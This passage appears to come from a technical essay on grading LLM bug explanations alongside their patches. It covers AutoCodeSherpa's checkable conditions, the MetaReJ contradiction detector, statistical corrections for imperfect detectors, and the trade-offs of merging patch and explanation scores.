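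Such predictions show what a model can work out about a bug, but the model could predict correctly and still write a false explanation. To grade the explanation, the evaluator has to derive the predictions from its text. For example, the even-length explanation implies that the old `last_page` works for nine items in pages of three, but running it once with those values shows that it doesn't.

*AutoCodeSherpa* provides a more systematic way to do this. The system writes its own explanation of a bug from the issue text and the old program, in the form of three conditions that a computer can check. An evaluator could translate a model's prose into the same form. For the pagination bug, the conditions might be:

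| Condition | What it describes | For `last_page` |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The inputs that trigger the bug | The list is longer than one page, and its length is a multiple of the page size |
| Infection | The wrong state inside the program | After the second line, `rest` is 0 and the list is longer than one page |
| Output | The failure that a user sees | The function returns more than one page of items |

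AutoCodeSherpa builds and checks these conditions in four steps:

1. A language model lists inputs that should trigger the bug, then writes a property-based test. This kind of test generates many inputs that meet a condition and checks the program's behaviour on each.
2. The system runs the test on the old program. If some inputs work correctly or fail for an unrelated reason, the model revises the test.
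3. The model chooses lines of code that all the triggering inputs reach and writes a condition on the variables at each line.
4. The system checks that each of these conditions holds for the triggering inputs and not for tests unrelated to the bug. The model gets up to five attempts to correct a condition.

The even-length explanation would fail at the second step, on inputs such as eight items in pages of three.

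AutoCodeSherpa with GPT-5-mini produced tests for 433 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The input condition was right in 85.7 per cent of these tests and the output condition in 79.0 per cent. Both were right in 73.4 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent of the model's first attempts, so checking and revising helped. The system also produced 1,001 infection conditions, of which 79.7 per cent held for the developers' bug-revealing tests and for none of their other tests.

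About a quarter of the tests and a fifth of the infection conditions were wrong even after passing AutoCodeSherpa's own checks. An evaluator can do better by also using the developer patch and the hidden tests, which the system didn't have.

An explanation can be false even if its conditions pass every check, because the tests only sample the possible inputs and a condition can be too narrow. Suppose an explanation attributes the failure to lists that have an even number of items and exactly fill more than one page. The old function fails on every such list, so the input condition passes, although the length doesn't have to be even. To catch this, a grader also has to try inputs outside the claimed trigger, such as nine items in pages of three.

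The conditions can also describe something that accompanies the bug without causing it. The task django-14539 concerns a bug in `urlize`. Django has two functions with that name, and one just calls the other. AutoCodeSherpa's conditions described the calling function, but the defect was in the one it calls.

It also matters where the evaluator places the infection condition. For the `find` bug, the value of `timearg` just before the call to `get_relative_timestamp` refutes the false explanation. A condition on its value during the second call to `get_comp_type` would not distinguish the true explanation from the false one, because under both the sign is gone by then.

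### Looking for contradictions

MetaReJ, the detector in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, doesn't need a reference diagnosis or a developer patch. It questions the model about altered versions of the program and looks for contradictions in the answers:

1. MetaReJ rewrites the buggy program in many ways. Some rewrites keep the program's behaviour, including the bug, and others change it so that the bug is different. It keeps a same-bug version only if it fails the same tests as the original, and a different-bug version only if it fails different tests.
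2. It selects five varied programs of each kind.
3. It shows the model the original program, the model's own patch and one of the rewritten programs, and asks how to fix the rewritten program.
4. It shows the model this new explanation with the original program and asks whether the explanation applies there. The model can answer yes, no or not sure.
5. It counts the contradictions. The model should answer yes if the rewritten program has the same bug and no if it has a different one. An answer of "not sure" counts as half a contradiction.

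The score is the average over all the questions:

score = (*S* + *D*) / 2*N*

Here *N* is the number of programs of each kind, *S* is the number of contradictions from programs with the same bug, and *D* is the number from programs with a different bug. MetaReJ flags the original explanation as wrong if the score is above 0.5.

Suppose the model answers no for two of the five programs with the same bug. For the five with a different bug, it answers yes three times and "not sure" once. Then *S* is 2, *D* is 3.5 and the score is 5.5/10, or 0.55, so MetaReJ flags the explanation.

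The researchers compared its flags with the human labels on their 1,756 explanations. In the table, precision is the share of flagged explanations that were wrong, recall is the share of wrong explanations that MetaReJ flagged, and specificity is the share of correct explanations that it left unflagged:

| System | Explanations that were wrong | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
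| ThinkRepair | 87.5% | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| ReInFix | 57.1% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| MORepair | 70.7% | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The precision reported for MORepair seems slightly too high, since the other figures in its row imply about 0.86.

Precision was high partly because most of the explanations were wrong. Flagging every ThinkRepair explanation would have given a precision of 0.875. If only 21 per cent of explanations were wrong, the recall and specificity in the table would give a precision of about 0.41 to 0.60, so about half the flags would be false alarms.

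MetaReJ also misses errors that the model makes consistently. For the Defects4J bug Lang-12, ThinkRepair's explanation wrongly identified a condition on two variables as the cause. When MetaReJ reordered some of the code without changing its behaviour, ThinkRepair gave the same wrong explanation and answered that it also applied to the original code. When MetaReJ removed the condition, ThinkRepair gave a different explanation and correctly answered that it didn't apply to the original. These answers were consistent with each other, so MetaReJ didn't flag the original explanation. The researchers found that such consistent errors were the most common reason MetaReJ missed incorrect explanations.

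Using an outside judge doesn't solve this problem. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered the questions in the fourth step, MetaReJ's precision fell for all three systems, and recall improved only slightly for two of them. Claude still judged whether new explanations fit the original program instead of checking the original explanation against the code.

MetaReJ may be less effective when the patch is correct, which is the case that matters most here. It gives the model the patch before prompting it for new explanations, then has the model judge whether each explanation can be used to fix the program. The model could reasonably say yes to an explanation that describes a working change but gives a false reason for it. The researchers don't report recall separately for correct patches.

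### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator follows the grading procedure for 200 bugs, with one submission for each, and gets these invented results:

| | Accurate explanation | Inaccurate explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| Incorrect patch | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Of the 140 correct patches, 30 had wrong explanations, a rate of 21 per cent. If the evaluator had published only the totals, with 70 per cent of patches and 65 per cent of explanations correct, readers could have used the limits derived earlier only to place this rate between 7 and 50 per cent.

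The table also shows how often a model writes a correct patch when its explanation is wrong, a figure missing from previous studies. The model does so for 30 of 70 bugs (43 per cent), compared with 110 of 130 (85 per cent) when the explanation is accurate. Knowing that a patch is correct raises the probability that its explanation is accurate from 65 to 79 per cent.

With only 140 correct patches, the rate is uncertain. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion:

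(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *r* = 30/140, *n* = 140 and *z* = 1.96, the 95 per cent interval is about 15 to 29 per cent. A second model with 20 wrong explanations among 140 correct patches would have a rate of 14 per cent, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The formula assumes that the results are independent. If a model attempts each bug several times, the evaluator should instead repeatedly draw bugs at random with replacement, keeping all attempts at each bug together, and recalculate the rate after each draw. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method for reviews of 82 scientific papers, redrawing the papers 10,000 times and taking the middle 95 per cent of the results.

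Counting incomplete explanations as wrong could change the result much more. If 25 of the 110 accurate explanations leave out the trigger, 55 of the 140 correct patches (39 per cent) have a false or incomplete explanation, almost twice the rate for false explanations alone.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

An evaluator with thousands of explanations may have to rely on a judge model or a detector such as MetaReJ. The share of explanations it flags is not the share that are wrong, because it misses some errors and raises some false alarms. If *w* is the true share of wrong explanations, then:

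flagged = recall × *w* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *w*)

Solving for *w* gives the correction:

*w* = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way. Epidemiologists used it in the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judge models, with recall and specificity estimated from a human-labelled sample.

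Take the 140 correct patches from the worked example and a detector with a recall of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.91, as MetaReJ had for ReInFix. It would flag about 15 of the 30 wrong explanations and 10 of the 110 accurate ones, for a total of 25, or 17.9 per cent. The corrected rate is close to the true 21 per cent:

(0.179 + 0.91 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.91 − 1) ≈ 0.22

The correction is sensitive to small errors in the detector's measured performance. With the same 25 flags, the corrected rate would be 13 per cent if the true specificity were 0.87 and 29 per cent if it were 0.95.

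The correction also magnifies chance variation in the number of flags. Even if the evaluator knew the recall and specificity exactly, the 95 per cent interval would be about 6 to 37 per cent, more than twice as wide as with human grades. Matching the precision of the human grades would take about five times as many correct patches. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when recall + specificity − 1 is small. When it is zero, the detector flags right and wrong explanations at the same rate, and no correction is possible.

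Recall and specificity also have to be measured on cases similar to the ones being scored. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applies a judge's error rates to comparisons between human reviews, although the sample used to measure those rates contained no such comparisons. The paper calls this "a plausible but untested assumption". In repair, wrong explanations may be subtler when the patch is correct than when it is bad. Recall measured on all patches would then be too high for the correct ones, and the corrected rate would be too low.

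The evaluator should therefore measure the detector on correct patches, but that takes a lot of human grading. If 21 per cent of correct patches have wrong explanations, people would have to grade the explanations of about 330 correct patches to find 70 wrong ones for measuring recall. Those grades would be enough to estimate the rate of wrong explanations to within about 4 or 5 percentage points without a detector.

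A detector is more useful when the evaluator can reuse its measured error rates for many models, which is reasonable only if those rates are similar for each model. MetaReJ is a poor candidate because it questions the model that wrote the explanation, and its recall ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 across just three systems. A fixed judge model is a better candidate, though the evaluator should still check it on a small sample from each new model.

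*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes an alternative that relies less on the detector. The evaluator starts with the rate people found in a labelled sample, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the detector's flag rates in the full set and in the sample. The fraction depends on how informative the detector is, so an uninformative detector barely changes the human estimate.

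### Whether to merge the two scores

A single score is convenient for ranking models, but a merged score has to assume how much an explanation is worth compared with a patch. That depends on who will use them. Suppose the model in the worked example is System A, and another model, System B, attempts the same 200 bugs:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 110 | 115 |
| Only the patch right | 30 | 5 |
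| Only the explanation right | 20 | 45 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Correct patches | 140 | 120 |
| Accurate explanations | 130 | 160 |

System B gets the higher merged score whether we count submissions with both parts right or average the patch and explanation scores (70 per cent to 67.5). But a company that runs repairs overnight, with nobody reading the explanations, would do better with System A, which fixes 20 more bugs.

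Explanations can still help identify bad patches in unattended repair. If the company could tell which of System A's explanations were accurate and accepted only those submissions, 85 per cent of the accepted patches would be correct, up from 70 per cent. However, it would also reject 30 correct patches because their explanations were inaccurate.

A real detector would help less. With a recall of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.91, it would raise the share of correct patches from 70 to only about 75 per cent, while rejecting about 25 correct patches. This assumes that the detector works equally well whether or not the patch is correct. Better tests would probably filter patches more efficiently, because they check the patch directly.

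System B is the better choice for an assistant that people learn from. Only 5 of its 120 correct patches come with a wrong explanation, compared with 30 of System A's 140. System B also accurately explains 45 bugs that it doesn't repair. Those explanations could still help a student find the fix, whereas a student could learn the wrong rule from a working patch with a false explanation.

When the explanation is meant to teach a student, the score should penalise false claims more than omissions, because a student can ask about something that is missing but may not notice something false. The score should also give some credit for an accurate explanation when the patch fails. These rules don't make sense for unattended repair.

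Porbeck and colleagues advise against reducing explanation quality to one number, and combining it with the patch score loses even more information. If an evaluator publishes all four counts, the company can choose System A and a teacher can choose System B from the same results.
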